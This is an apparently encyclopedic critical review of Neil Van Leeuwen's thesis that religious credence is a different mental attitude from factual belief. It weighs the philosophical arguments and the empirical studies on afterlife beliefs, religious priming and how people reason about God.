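# Religious credence and factual belief: are they two different attitudes?

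## Attitudes, contents and the claim that "belief" names two things

Religious credence is a term from the philosophy of mind and the cognitive science of religion. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) uses it for the attitude he thinks people typically take to the doctrines and stories of their religion. He contrasts it with factual belief, the matter-of-fact attitude people take to things like the layout of their street. English uses "belief" for both, and most philosophers and psychologists have assumed that the word names one kind of mental state. Van Leeuwen argues that it names at least two, which arise in different ways and have different effects on thought and action. His critics, including the philosopher Neil Levy, reply that it names only one.

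In one of Van Leeuwen's examples, Jennifer did not read the news in April 2013, when Margaret Thatcher died, and believes that Thatcher is alive. Sam, a devout Christian, believes that Jesus Christ is alive. The sentences reporting these beliefs have the same form, and each describes someone as taking a famous figure to be alive. But Jennifer simply remembers various leaders and takes some of them to be alive and others dead, while Sam reveres what he believes, and believing it is part of his identity. Van Leeuwen hypothesizes that "believes" expresses a different relation in each case.

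The example alone cannot settle whether there are two attitudes, because Thatcher and Jesus are also different subjects, and a sceptic may attribute the whole difference to that. To separate the two explanations, we need to distinguish what a person believes (the content) from how she believes it (the attitude).

### Content and attitude

Bob believes that coffee is acidic, while a second person only hypothesises that it is. A third person hypothesises that coffee is alkaline, and a fourth believes that it is. Bob and the second person have different attitudes, belief and hypothesis, towards the same content, the proposition that coffee is acidic. Bob and the fourth person both have beliefs, but with incompatible contents. Attitude and content therefore vary independently, and a description of a mental state has to give both.

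Van Leeuwen uses "attitude" to mean the general functional role that a mind gives to a representation, which covers what brings the state about, what makes the person drop it, and how it affects her reasoning and behaviour while she has it. Someone who believes that coffee is acidic will avoid it when her stomach is bad, whereas someone who hypothesises that coffee is acidic will look for litmus paper to test it.

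Van Leeuwen places the distinction within a scheme from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who analysed states such as beliefs and desires into four elements: an organism, a representation in its mind, the proposition that the representation means, and the organism's relation to that proposition. This relation is the attitude. The representation also has a format, which is distinct from both the proposition and the attitude. A person who grew up counting in base sixteen would use a different mental symbol from most people's to think that twice ten is twenty, yet she would believe the same thing in the same way. Van Leeuwen complains that earlier work says much about contents and formats but little about attitudes.

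His subject is cognitive attitudes, which represent how things are or might be. They include believing, supposing, imagining and hypothesising. Desires and hopes are not cognitive attitudes, because they represent how a person would like things to be.

### Why guiding action does not single out belief

If attitudes are functional roles, it is natural to look for the role of belief in action. The standard account comes from Donald Davidson. Suppose a woman wants a beer and believes that there is beer in the fridge. The want and the belief together cause her to go to the fridge, and they also make it reasonable for her to go. Davidson called such a pair a "primary reason" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). He insisted that the pair causes the action as well as justifying it. People often have several reasons for an action but act on only one of them, and in his view only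 causation can account for that (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Herbert Davidson*). On this belief-desire model, a belief is a state that joins with desires to produce actions that would satisfy those desires if the belief were true.

David Velleman objected in 2000 that imagining fits the same description. A boy, Benny, whose mother is away, imagines that his teddy is mommy, wants to hug mommy, and hugs the teddy. The hug would give him what he wants if what he imagines were true. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a seminar handout on Velleman's essay, lists cases of his that don't involve play. A man mutters to his absent boss what he would like to tell him. Another man, hanging at a great height in a metal cage he knows is secure, clings to the bars because he imagines falling.

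A defender of Davidson can deny that imagining moves anyone to act, and suggest instead that a child who pretends to be an elephant merely believes that elephants behave in certain ways and wants to behave like one. Velleman thought this account makes the child far too detached from her own game. It also doesn't explain how children invent new ways of pretending, or why they usually pretend better than adults even though they are worse at telling fact from fiction.

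Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich offered a more careful version, in which the pretender has a conditional belief about what would happen if the premise of the game were true, and a desire to act accordingly. In *The Motivational Role of Belief*, Van Leeuwen replies that he can play a student who shoots a professor over a bad grade without ever having believed that he would shoot someone over a grade. This counts against explaining pretence by beliefs about what the player himself would do. *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining* (2025) reports that, for Peter Langland-Hassan, imagining something can be believing that it is true according to the pretence. The example has less force against this view, because a player can believe that the student in the game shoots the professor without believing that he himself would.

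Philosophers have not settled this question. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) lists six works, ranging from Velleman's to one published in 2019, that use pretence to argue that imaginings sometimes motivate action as beliefs do, and it notes that the claim repeatedly faces an objection. The question also matters for religious credence, which Van Leeuwen models on imagining and related attitudes. If imagining were only belief with an unusual content, he would lose his clearest example of a separate attitude that guides behaviour.

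If Velleman is right about Benny, something besides the power to combine with desire must separate belief from imagining, supposition and hypothesis. Velleman proposed that a person believes something when she regards it as true and either her intentions or some system in her mind regulates this so that she regards it as true only if it is. The handout gives a counterexample, credited to Rosen, in which a history teacher tells a student to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The student lets the facts govern what she imagines, but she is still only imagining. Velleman could reply that she is forming mental pictures, and that in doing so she does not regard anything as true. *Aiming at Truth* raises a related proposal, which is to define belief by both its effect on action and how it is formed, on the ground that assumptions and imaginings do not respond to evidence as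 beliefs do.

Van Leeuwen accepts from Velleman's examples that imagining sometimes combines with desire in the way that belief does, but he denies that the two therefore have the same effects on behaviour overall. In his counterexample, Josh learns that his late uncle has left him one of two houses, either one with an ocean view or one inland with rats. Whichever he inherits, he vividly imagines having inherited the other. Both sets of contents are in his mind either way, and only the attitudes are swapped. If believing and imagining had the same effects, he would act identically in the two situations. In fact he shops for surfboards if he inherits the ocean-view house and calls an exterminator if he inherits the one with rats. Velleman can reply that Josh's beliefs counteract his imaginings. The handout's objection is that if beliefs and imaginings dispose people to act in exactly the same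 ways, nothing explains why the beliefs should override the imaginings.

Van Leeuwen fills the gap with a difference of rank. He recalls playing heroes and monsters in a muddy field as a boy, with sticks for swords, when his friend Chris called out that he was stuck. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. Chris answered that he was really stuck, so Van Leeuwen stopped playing and went to pull his friend's boot out of the mud, and then they returned to their game. The imaginings guided the stabbing and the spells. The belief that this was a game allowed them to do so, and a change in that belief stopped them.

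### Two forerunners

Michael Bratman had already described an attitude that works this way, which he called acceptance in a context. A builder suspects that he will get good prices on materials, but takes it for granted that he won't when he draws up the year's budget. He reasons and acts on that assumption while he budgets, because wrongly expecting good prices would cost him more than wrongly expecting bad ones. In casual conversation he goes by his suspicion instead. For Bratman, beliefs form the default background to all practical reasoning, and an acceptance adjusts that background for one purpose.

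Van Leeuwen generalises the idea to what he calls secondary cognitive attitudes, which include imagining, hypothesis and assumption for the sake of argument. Each guides action in its own practical setting, the kind of situation a person takes herself to be in, while factual belief continues to operate in the background. The setting for imagining is make-believe, for hypothesis it is inquiry, and for assumption it is the argument.

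The anthropologist Dan Sperber drew a distinction that bears more directly on religion, between intuitive beliefs, which people hold directly from perception and spontaneous inference, and reflective beliefs, which they hold because some further belief supports them. A churchgoer may accept that God is three persons in one because she believes that what her church teaches is true, even if she doesn't clearly understand the doctrine. Sperber's distinction concerns how the mind structures representations, with one embedded in another. Van Leeuwen regards this as a theory of format, and thinks it describes many religious ideas well but leaves open what attitude people take to them.

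### The Religious Credence Thesis

Van Leeuwen argues that "psychology and epistemology should posit distinct cognitive attitudes of religious credence and factual belief". His reason is that people characteristically form and revise the two attitudes in different ways, and that the two characteristically have different effects. He allows a good deal of overlap on both counts.

He compares "belief" with "jade". For centuries people thought jade was one substance, but chemists found that the word covered two, jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium) and nephrite (a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron). People had grouped them together because they look alike. Nobody was misusing the word, but mineralogists who kept to everyday usage would have missed a real division.

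He opposes what this report calls the single-belief view, which holds that belief is one type of attitude and that beliefs differ in their effects because they differ in content. He thinks most researchers assume this view without arguing for it. His argument against them appeals to consistency. Everybody agrees that believing differs from imagining and hypothesising, and some set of properties must justify that division. If religious attitudes turn out to lack those properties too, they should be classed with imagining and hypothesising. The argument depends on this empirical premise, and most of the controversy is about whether religious attitudes do lack the properties and, if so, whether content could explain it.

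Factual belief has three such properties, in addition to the role that Davidson described. Factual beliefs guide action in every practical setting where their content is relevant. They supply the background information that people use to draw inferences among their other attitudes. And contrary evidence tends to extinguish them, whether or not the person wants to give them up.

On this theory, religious credences generally lack those three features, and they have three others. People who act on a religious credence consider the action virtuous because the credence guides it. They elaborate on their credences imaginatively, adding details that no rational inference supports. They also form and abandon credences on the word of special authorities, whose influence comes from their revered character and anointed role rather than their reliability.

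### What the thesis does not claim

In epistemology and decision theory, a "credence" is a degree of confidence, such as 0.7 in rain tomorrow. Van Leeuwen does not use the word in this sense. Someone who is only fairly sure that the supermarket closes at nine still has a factual belief, and it would not become a religious credence if she grew less confident.

The thesis also does not imply that religious claims are false. Truth depends on how a content relates to the world, whereas the thesis concerns attitudes. Jennifer's factual belief about Thatcher is false, and a religious credence may be true. For the same reason, we cannot infer the attitude from the content. A student in Cleveland who misreads his history book may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a committed Maoist may hold a religious credence with the same content. In the Thatcher and Jesus example,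 by contrast, the contents differ. In *Religion as Make-Believe*, a short essay on his 2023 book of the same name, Van Leeuwen writes that "anything can be sacralized" and applies the point to disputes over climate change, in which he thinks questions of fact have become markers of identity.

Van Leeuwen thinks that religion and science can contradict each other even if religious credence and factual belief are different attitudes, since most religions make descriptive claims about the world. The claim that the earth is only a few thousand years old, for example, contradicts geology whatever attitude a person takes to it. He therefore rejects the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that religion and science are "non-overlapping magisteria", two domains whose teachings cannot in principle contradict each other. He suspects that Gould sensed a difference between two attitudes and mistook it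 for a difference between two subject matters.

Finally, the division is not sharp. Van Leeuwen treats the properties, some of which vary independently, as dimensions of a space of possible attitudes. Factual belief and religious credence are "attractor positions" in that space, regions where human attitudes tend to cluster. He took the notion from work on ritual and culture, where it helps explain why only some possible rituals occur. Some attitudes fall outside both clusters. For instance, people's untaught expectations about how objects move guide action in every setting and support inference generally, but education and evidence do little to change them. He calls these close cousins of factual belief.

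Because of this looseness, one believer whose faith gives way to evidence does not refute the theory. The theory still depends on the general pattern. If the properties did not occur together, or if most religious attitudes clustered with beliefs about supermarkets, there would be no second cluster for the term "religious credence" to name.

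## When a belief guides action

While the boys played in the muddy field, their belief that this was only a game kept guiding their behaviour. Van Leeuwen calls this property practical setting independence, or setting independence for short. By his definition, a single attitude is setting independent if and only if it guides behaviour in every practical setting where its content is relevant to what the person does. A class of attitudes is setting independent if and only if people use it to guide action in all practical settings.

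Without the word "relevant", no belief would meet the first definition. Van Leeuwen's beliefs that Napoleon was French and led armies normally don't affect how he orders a pizza. But if he learned that the shop gave a discount for knowing Napoleon trivia, those beliefs would guide his answers. They would also guide him in a game of make-believe about Napoleon. If he had been imagining that he was Napoleon, however, he wouldn't tell the shop that he was Napoleon in reply to a trivia question, even though Napoleon would be relevant.

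Religious credence could fail the first definition and still meet the second. People might act on some religious idea in every setting, even if each particular idea fails to guide them in some settings where it is relevant. So a study which finds that people stop relying on one religious idea in one setting bears on the first definition. Showing that religious credence also fails the second would require finding settings in which people act on no religious credence at all. Nearly all the evidence concerns particular ideas.

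Relevance is also harder to judge for religious ideas than for everyday facts. If God sees everything, that would seem to bear on everything a person does. But Van Leeuwen makes an exception for lapses such as forgetting, and he has to, because people often forget plain facts. So when a religious idea doesn't affect someone's behaviour, we need to know whether she had it in mind.

### Belief inside the game

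Van Leeuwen cites an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten (1996) as evidence that factual belief keeps working during play. Adults and children pretended to be on a picnic, using a piece of Play-Doh as a cookie. When an adult really bit into it, the children were surprised and even disconcerted. A child who had confused the pretence with reality would have thought the adult was biting a real cookie and would not have been surprised.

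Van Leeuwen concludes that the children kept track throughout the game of the fact that the "cookie" was Play-Doh. Their surprise shows only that this belief was available when the adult took the bite, but the definition requires no more than that. Factual belief can stop a game, as it did in the muddy field, but it also guides play. A child must know what Play-Doh is like to handle it as a cookie. Similarly, an actress must remember where the trap door is to drop through it, and a devout Catholic taking the sacrament is aware of the wafer's texture.

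Religious credence, on this theory, lacks that kind of reach. It guides people in religious settings and mostly goes idle elsewhere. (A subheading in the 2014 draft announces that religious credence "Lacks Practical Setting Dependence", but the argument beneath it requires "independence".)

### Two stories about a death

The main evidence comes from interviews about death. In *Children's Acceptance of Conflicting Testimony*, Harris and Giménez (2005) told children aged 7 and 11 from secular state schools in Madrid two stories about the death of a grandparent. In one story a doctor talks to a child about what happened to the grandparent, and in the other a priest does. After each story, the children were asked whether various bodily and mental processes continue after death. After the doctor's story, they mostly said that these processes stop, but after the priest's story they said that some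 continue, especially mental ones. The contrast was clearer among the 11-year-olds.

Astuti and Harris (2008), in *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, used a similar method with the Vezo, a fishing people of Madagascar's western coast who honour their ancestors. Rita Astuti, an anthropologist who had done long fieldwork in the village of Betania, interviewed 56 children aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults aged 19 to 71. Half of each group heard about Rampy, who catches malaria, gets four injections in hospital and dies three days after arriving. The other half heard about Rapeto, who dies with many grandchildren around him. They often dream of him, and his family is happy because the work on his tomb has gone well.

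Astuti then asked everyone the same fourteen questions. Seven were about the body, such as whether the dead man's eyes work and whether his heart beats. The other seven were about the mind, such as whether he can hear people talk, knows his wife's name and misses his children. People who had heard the story about the corpse said on average that 12.1 of the fourteen functions had stopped, compared with 9.9 for people who had heard the story about the tomb. After the corpse story, 46% of the children and 35% of the adults said that all fourteen had stopped. After the tomb story, 4% of the children and 17% of the adults said so.

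Van Leeuwen explains the result by saying that the Vezo hold two attitudes, a factual belief that the ancestor is a lifeless corpse and a religious credence that the ancestor can see. The tomb story activates the credence, which is inactive outside religious settings. The factual belief remains active in every setting.

The stories clearly affected people's answers, but only moderately, by about two questions in fourteen. Even after hearing about the tomb, people said that most functions had ended. Each Vezo participant heard only one story, so the experiment compared two groups and did not track whether anyone's answers changed. This matters because, as Astuti reports in *Ancestors and the afterlife*, not everyone in the village believes that a person's spirit survives death, and those who do interpret the belief in many ways. Harris and Giménez appear to have questioned the same children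 after both stories, which is better evidence that the same person can give both answers.

Hearing a story about a tomb also differs from attending a ritual. All the Vezo participants took part in the same sort of interview, and only the story changed. If a practical setting is the kind of situation a person takes herself to be in, the two groups may have been in the same one. The only behaviour the experiment measured was answering questions, although the definition of setting independence is about guiding behaviour generally.

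One result does not fit the two-attitude explanation well. If people use the factual belief that the body is lifeless in every setting, the tomb story should change their answers about the mind but not about the body. Astuti and Harris found no reliable difference between the story's effects on the two kinds of answer. With about a hundred participants, they could have missed a modest difference, and Van Leeuwen allows that people may set some factual beliefs aside for some purposes in a ritual. Still, the experiment does not confirm that people use the factual conception in every setting and the religious one only in some.

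### Corpses and ancestors in daily life

In her fieldwork, Astuti observed that the Vezo wash a corpse in cold water because it "can't feel anything", and yank the tangles out of its hair. Just before the coffin is nailed shut, adults make the dead person's children look at their parent's face and tell them never to call that name again. The adults are now treating the dead parent as someone who could return and interfere with the living.

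These actions are more persuasive than the interviews, since people handle the same body in two ways. They also help Van Leeuwen answer the objection that the factual belief depends on its setting too, because it falls out of use in the ritual. He replies that people still rely on the corpse being lifeless while they honour the ancestor, since they carry it about and do not expect it to move by itself.

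However, the washing and the warning are part of the same funeral, so the change from one treatment to the other doesn't coincide with a change from everyday life to ritual. Astuti and Harris suppose that people use each conception in different circumstances, and they don't treat either as the permanent background to the other. They conclude that researchers should study when people draw on the idea of powerful ancestors, rather than whether they believe in ancestors.

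The Vezo take the ancestors into account on many occasions, including when they decide which foods to avoid, whom to marry, where to build a house and when to leave on a journey. Before starting something important, they inform the ancestors, who would otherwise question them about it. Someone who breaks a taboo expects to fall ill. These practices are a problem for a theory that says belief in ancestors mostly doesn't guide behaviour outside ritual.

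Van Leeuwen can answer that the setting for religious credence is wider than ritual. Following Atran and Norenzayan, he includes encounters with death, birth and unexplained illness, strange coincidences, and challenges to a person's identity, along with the practices and places that call such things to mind. Dreams of the dead and fear of illness clearly fit this description. House-building and marriage may fit it too, but then the setting covers much of Vezo life, and an attitude that guides action only in that setting differs less from one that guides action everywhere.

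According to Van Leeuwen's summary, Bek and Lock (2011) prompted some participants to think in biological terms, gave others an emotional prompt and gave a third group none. Participants expressed less belief in an afterlife after the biological prompt, while the other two groups expressed it equally. One may read this as evidence that people ordinarily believe in an afterlife and that thinking about biology suppresses the belief.

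Van Leeuwen replies that the emotional prompt was not religious, so the experiment did not repeat the earlier comparison. He adds that the biological prompt did reduce expressed afterlife belief, so such belief depends to some extent on setting. Both points are fair, but he concedes a good deal with the second. On his theory, a religious credence should be inactive until something religious prompts it. In this experiment, people given no prompt expressed as much belief as people given the emotional one, and only the biological prompt made a difference. After two further studies, Huang, Cheng and Zhu (2013) concluded that their results "fine-tune" the claim that afterlife beliefs depend on context. Van Leeuwen agrees that the claim needs fine-tuning but denies that it must be abandoned.

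A second experiment by Astuti and Harris shows at least that Vezo children don't start out believing that minds survive death. They asked 34 younger children about a dead man and a dead bird, without telling either story. The 7-year-olds said that about 22 of 28 functions had stopped, and they did not distinguish bodily functions from mental ones. The 5-year-olds answered at chance, perhaps partly because Vezo children of that age are very shy of adults' questions. In the main experiment, adults attributed the most mental life to the dead. So the idea of a surviving mind comes after the biological understanding of death and grows stronger with age. This doesn't settle what Bek and Lock's result means, because an adult can acquire a belief late and then hold it in every setting.

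### Must the single-belief view posit odd contents?

Van Leeuwen thinks the afterlife studies are a problem for his opponents, who trace differences in behaviour to the content of beliefs. They would have to say the Vezo hold beliefs such as "if I am in a religious ritual, the ancestor can see" and "if I am in a naturalistic setting, the ancestor is a lifeless corpse". Together these imply that the ancestor gains and loses his sight as the believer walks in and out of the ritual. Nobody seems to believe this. Positing two attitudes with simple contents explains the Vezo's answers without attributing such a belief to them.

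This is a good argument against conditional contents. The two-attitude account also needs a rule for when people use the credence, but that rule is part of how the mind works, and the person need not believe it. For example, a child who stops pretending to be a pirate at dinner time doesn't believe that being a pirate depends on the time of day.

The single-belief view can, however, attribute more ordinary beliefs to the Vezo. They distinguish the body (*vata*), the mind (*say*) and the spirit (*fanahy*), and most adults hold that the spirit leaves the body permanently at death. Someone can believe in every setting, without contradiction, that the corpse sees nothing and that the spirit sees. If Astuti asks her about a dead man, "Does he see things around or not?", she has to decide whether "he" is the corpse or the spirit. She may think of the corpse after a story about injections and of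 the spirit after a story about grandchildren's dreams. Astuti and Harris note that their wording left people free to think of the dead man in either way.

Astuti also asked about the body, the mind and the spirit by name, which provides a partial check on this explanation. Seventeen adults said that the body had stopped working but the mind had not, and none said the reverse. Twelve said that the mind had stopped but the spirit had not, and three said the reverse. So many adults do draw the distinctions this explanation requires. The story still had some effect on answers to the named questions. People who heard about the corpse said on average that 2.33 of the three had stopped, compared with 1.98 for those who heard about the tomb. Ambiguity about who "he" is can't easily account for that difference, but it is small and only just statistically significant. It also combines the three answers,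 so we cannot tell whether the story changed anyone's mind about the spirit.

Another possibility is that some people are unsure. A nervous passenger may call flying dangerous after reading about a crash and safe after reading the accident statistics. We would say that she wavers, without supposing that she has two kinds of belief about aeroplanes. A Vezo adult who wonders whether the dead remember anything could waver in the same way, depending on which considerations a story brought to mind. Critics of the two-attitude theory also argue that context affects beliefs about science.

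The argument from odd contents therefore defeats one version of the single-belief view. It would be stronger with evidence that a person with a settled opinion, thinking of the same being throughout, relied on the religious idea in one setting and ignored it in another. Children's reports about the Mexican Day of the Dead show how hard such evidence is to find. According to Child and Family Blog's *How Do Young Children Make Sense of Death?*, most children in one line of research say that dead relatives come and eat the food laid out for them, although they also understand that the dead cannot eat. These children may have two attitudes, or they may have one belief about bodies and another about visiting spirits.

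### Sundays and the call to prayer

Field studies avoid some of these problems, since they record what people do with their money. Malhotra (2010) studied appeals to keep bidding in online auctions for secular charities. When the appeal mentioned charity, religious people responded more than others on days when they attended their place of worship, but no differently on other days. This pattern did not appear when the appeal was to competitiveness. Duhaime (2015) had shopkeepers in the old city of Marrakesh make a more or less generous choice about money. They were more generous when they could hear the Islamic call to prayer.

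Both results fit the idea that religious attitudes guide behaviour only in certain settings, but they fit a simpler explanation equally well. A driver who knows the speed limit slows down when she sees a speed camera. Her belief about the limit is factual, and the camera draws her attention to it and gives her a reason to care. A church service or a call to prayer may do the same for a believer. It may also remind her of a rule about generosity, or of what her neighbours expect, without affecting any belief about what exists. Neither study measured what participants took to be true when they decided.

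The case of Napoleon suggests how to separate attitude from attention. A man ordering a pizza can vividly imagine that he is Napoleon, and attend to the thought, without acting on it. The equivalent in religion would be a believer who, on an ordinary weekday, thought of what her religion teaches, saw that it bore on her decision, and still acted as if it were false. She would also have to care about the consequences, since people often ignore plain facts about their health or savings when they want something else. Malhotra and Duhaime did not look for believers like this.

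Van Leeuwen also appeals to everyday observation. Ministers complain about "once-a-week Christians", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett remarks that people who believe God is always watching do things they wouldn't do in front of their mothers. The content of the beliefs could explain some of this behavior, since a mother reacts at once, while believers may expect God to forgive them or to punish them only after death.

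In *Working for Faith* (2019), a post for Philosophy Talk, Van Leeuwen answers a challenge his host raised in a radio discussion, that for someone like the philosopher Kierkegaard, true faith is demanding and not a once-a-week matter. Van Leeuwen replies that this supports his theory. The belief that San Francisco is in California takes no effort to use and comes to mind whenever it is relevant. Even the most devout, he writes, have to work at acting on their faith, which is why people speak of struggling with it.

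Effort is a sensible thing to look for, and psychologists could measure it, but it is different from setting independence. Someone who acts on her faith in every relevant setting meets the definition of setting independence, however hard she finds it. The difficulty may also come from acting on a belief rather than maintaining it. A person may easily remember that smoking causes cancer but struggle to act on it. Van Leeuwen allows for such failures of motivation and says that the factual belief itself takes no effort to maintain. To show that religious belief does, he would have to separate the effort of keeping a doctrine in mind from the effort of doing what it requires, but the post offers examples and no measurements.

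### Analytic thinking

In 2014 Van Leeuwen proposed that analytic thinking is one thing that can switch off a religious credence, citing experiments by Gervais and Norenzayan (2012). As he summarised them, people reported less belief in supernatural beings after an analytic task, such as solving mathematical problems. The effect appeared in both religious and non-religious people, and even a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* produced it. He called this "analytic deactivation" and took it to show that people were falling back on their factual beliefs.

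He valued the experiments because the content of the beliefs did not seem to explain the results. People can think analytically about gods and ghosts, for example by setting a mathematical problem about ghosts. He inferred that the cause was the attitude, which people typically use when they are not thinking analytically.

The finding did not replicate in two later studies. Sanchez and colleagues (2017) repeated the statue experiment with a much larger sample and found no evidence that the statue reduced religious belief. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated it as one of 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, and they did not find the effect either.

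Because the replications failed, the theory loses its experimental account of how people leave the religious setting, along with the one result that couldn't be explained by the ambiguity of a question about a dead man. The failures don't show that religious credences stay active while people do mathematics, since a stronger manipulation might still have an effect, but these experiments no longer give any reason to believe that they switch off. Van Leeuwen cites other research in which people who think more analytically tend to be less religious. That research compares different people, so it isn't evidence that an individual's belief fades when she starts to analyse something.

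### Opening the refrigerator

Many believers say that their faith is with them all the time, and they say yes if asked on a weekday whether God exists. Van Leeuwen thinks such answers are misleading. Acting on a religious credence, especially professing it, signals that a person belongs to a group. Any situation that tests her membership can therefore bring the credence into use, and a question about her faith is such a test. He compares the questioner to someone who opens a refrigerator to see whether the light is always on, and finds it on each time because opening the door turns it on.

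The argument identifies a real problem, which is that direct questions about doctrine are a poor way to find out what guides people when nobody is asking. Astuti's essay *What happens after death* makes the related point that what people put into words is limited evidence of what they think. In her earlier research, Vezo adults said one thing about how children come to resemble their parents but relied on something else when she asked them to predict new cases. She therefore asked detailed questions about particular functions, because a general question about the afterlife would have drawn out opinions that people had already formulated.

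Van Leeuwen concludes that participants in a study of setting dependence must not feel that their religious commitment is in question. He names three studies that he thinks meet this condition, two on death and one on analytic thinking. Replications of the analytic thinking study failed, which leaves only the two on death. The Vezo interviews meet the condition fairly well. Astuti asked about an invented man and told people that the questions had more than one possible answer and that she was interested in different opinions. About a third of the adults who heard the corpse story then said that nothing of him survived, so being asked about the dead did not by itself make them profess belief in ancestors.

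The argument becomes a problem when it is used to dismiss contrary evidence. If a believer ignores her religion on Tuesday, a defender of the theory can call that setting dependence. If she affirms it when asked on Tuesday, the defender can say the question put her in the religious setting. If she acts on it all week, the defender can say the effort this takes shows that it was never a factual belief. The defender could likewise suggest that Bek and Lock's participants, who expressed belief in an afterlife without any prompt, felt that the questionnaire tested their identity. A defender who is free enough to decide afterwards what the setting was could reconcile the theory with any of these observations.

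One can check the refrigerator light without opening the door, for instance by leaving a camera inside. Similarly, researchers can record what believers do when nobody is asking about religion, as Malhotra did with the bidders. They would have to decide in advance which situations count as religious, without relying on the believer's own behaviour. Researchers can do this with children's play, since a child usually announces that a game has begun. But Van Leeuwen deliberately defines the religious setting loosely, because it varies between cultures, and he includes any situation that creates a need to belong.

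Astuti and Harris propose another indirect test: making people answer quickly while under mental strain. If there is any difference, they expect the idea of death as annihilation to come more easily, whichever story people have heard. That result would support an asymmetry between the two conceptions of death, although it could reflect how well practised each idea is. It would challenge the theory more directly if believers who were alone, on an ordinary day and not in a crisis, regularly changed their practical plans because of a religious doctrine as readily as because of a new bus timetable.

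## What a belief lets a person infer

Someone who believes that the last bus leaves at eleven can infer that a guest who stays until midnight will need a taxi. She can also use the belief to make up a story in which a character misses the bus and walks home. Van Leeuwen thinks that factual beliefs supply the background for both kinds of inference, and that no other attitude does this generally. He calls this property cognitive governance and argues that religious credence lacks it.

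### A statue falls into the sea

If you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat into the ocean, you will probably go on to imagine it sinking. Logic alone doesn't require this, since you might have imagined a statue that floats. Van Leeuwen explains that you factually believe that the *David* is marble and that marble sinks in water. You use these beliefs to get from one imagining to the next, often without noticing.

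Your beliefs about marble can lead you from imagining that the *David* falls to imagining that it sinks. But imagining the fall, even combined with those beliefs, does not produce a factual belief that the statue is sinking. If it did, he remarks, you would probably call the Italian coast guard.

He defines governing as a relation between classes of attitudes. Class X governs class Y if and only if attitudes in X supply the background information for inferences from members of Y to new members of Y. Every class trivially governs itself, so imaginings govern imaginings. On his theory, factual belief is unusual because it also governs the other attitudes.

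Van Leeuwen also argues that factual beliefs must govern imaginings and not the reverse. If imaginings informed factual beliefs as freely as factual beliefs inform imaginings, the two classes would come to have the same contents, and people would lose track of what is real whenever they read a novel. Tamar Gendler has described cases of what she calls contagion, in which imaginings do affect beliefs. He replies that some influence across the boundary doesn't remove it. His argument rules out unrestricted influence in both directions, but it leaves room for an attitude that supports some factual inferences and not others, and a religious attitude might be like that.

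Factual beliefs govern inference except when they contradict what a person is imagining. If you imagine that marble floats, you have to leave out your belief that it sinks. Nichols and Stich had already pointed out that such beliefs stop serving as background for inference while the pretence lasts.

Van Leeuwen extends the account to hypotheses. A chemist who hypothesises that a reaction produces acetylene, and who factually believes that acetylene is flammable, will also hypothesise that the reaction produces something flammable, which she can test with a flame. If she believes that the reaction produces acetylene but only hypothesises that acetylene is flammable, she will not yet believe that the product burns. He knew of no experiments on this point and relied on reflection.

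### Spilled milk and unfinished stories

In one experiment on imagining (Harris and Kavanaugh 1993), as Van Leeuwen describes it, children watched a teddy "pour" pretend milk, and the experimenter then asked them to dry the wet part of the floor. They reliably sponged the area directly below where the teddy had poured, although the experimenter had not pointed it out. They must have used what they knew about falling liquids to decide where the imaginary puddle was.

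Weisberg and Goodstein (2009) asked people what would be true in stories they had read. Readers generally assumed that mathematical and scientific facts, social conventions and contingent facts also held in the story, though this depended on how closely its world resembled the real one. Weisberg and colleagues (2013) had children choose pictures to continue a story. The children strongly preferred realistic continuations, even when the story so far had been fantastical, whereas adults tended to choose fantastical continuations for fantastical stories.

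The adults' choices show that people use more than facts about the real world to fill in a story. Van Leeuwen calls the extra material "genre truths" and thinks it doesn't affect his argument, because factual beliefs still supply the most basic information. But genre truths do matter for religion. A reader who knows that vampires in stories fear sunlight can use this to predict the plot without believing in vampires. Likewise, an atheist who knows that Christians describe God as present everywhere can use that to follow a story about God. So if people fail to use the doctrine in such a story, the reason can't simply be that they don't factually believe it.

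### Remembering what God did

In the main experiment on doctrine and inference, the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil (1996, *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*) asked whether people think about God in daily life the way their stated theology describes him. They expected participants to answer direct questions with that theology, so they tested people's memory for stories instead.

University students listened to eight recorded stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy swimming alone gets his leg caught between two rocks and prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long he pushes one of the rocks and frees the boy. After each story, the students answered three questions about who its main character was and what sort of person had written it, partly to delay the memory test. For the test, they heard a series of statements and had about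 two seconds after each to mark whether the story had included it.

Of the 66 statements, 44 concerned basic facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. The other 22 gave God human limitations that had not appeared in the stories. One was that God had just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy, though God could have answered both prayers at once.

The students were right about 86.2% of the basic facts but only 38.8% of the statements about God, which described him as, for example, moving from place to place, attending to one thing at a time or being unable to hear two birds over the noise of a jet. They wrongly accepted the rest of these statements. But on a questionnaire, 94.4% of them agreed that God can perform several mental activities at once, and nobody chose the answer that he is in one place at a time.

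Van Leeuwen concludes that the students' religious credences did little to govern what they imagined. They professed that God has unlimited powers but did not infer that he might help two people at the same time. Instead, they filled in the story with their intuitive expectations about how agents behave.

He describes the participants as coming from religions that teach these doctrines. But many of the students said they were atheists or agnostics, and the instructions asked everyone to assume that God exists. An atheist who ticks "God knows everything" is reporting what she thinks the idea of God includes, not expressing a religious credence. The averages combine believers and non-believers, so they don't show that a religious attitude caused the errors.

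### A different attitude or a difficult doctrine?

In a second version of Barrett and Keil's experiment, fifteen other students heard the same stories with a futuristic supercomputer, Uncomp, in place of God. The students first learned that Uncomp consists of tiny disks covering the whole earth, that the disks do not move, and that it can do many things in many places at once. They made only one error between them on a quiz about this description, and the experimenter corrected it. They were still right about only 49.1% of the statements that gave Uncomp human limitations, and some remembered it as moving.

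Nobody has a religious attitude to Uncomp. Although Uncomp was fictional, the students factually believed that the description they had just heard ruled out movement. That belief should have governed what they imagined, just as your belief about marble governs what you imagine about the *David*. Evidently a factual belief about an unfamiliar and complicated idea can fail to govern imagination. The students did make more errors about God than about Uncomp, but years of hearing about God in human terms could account for that.

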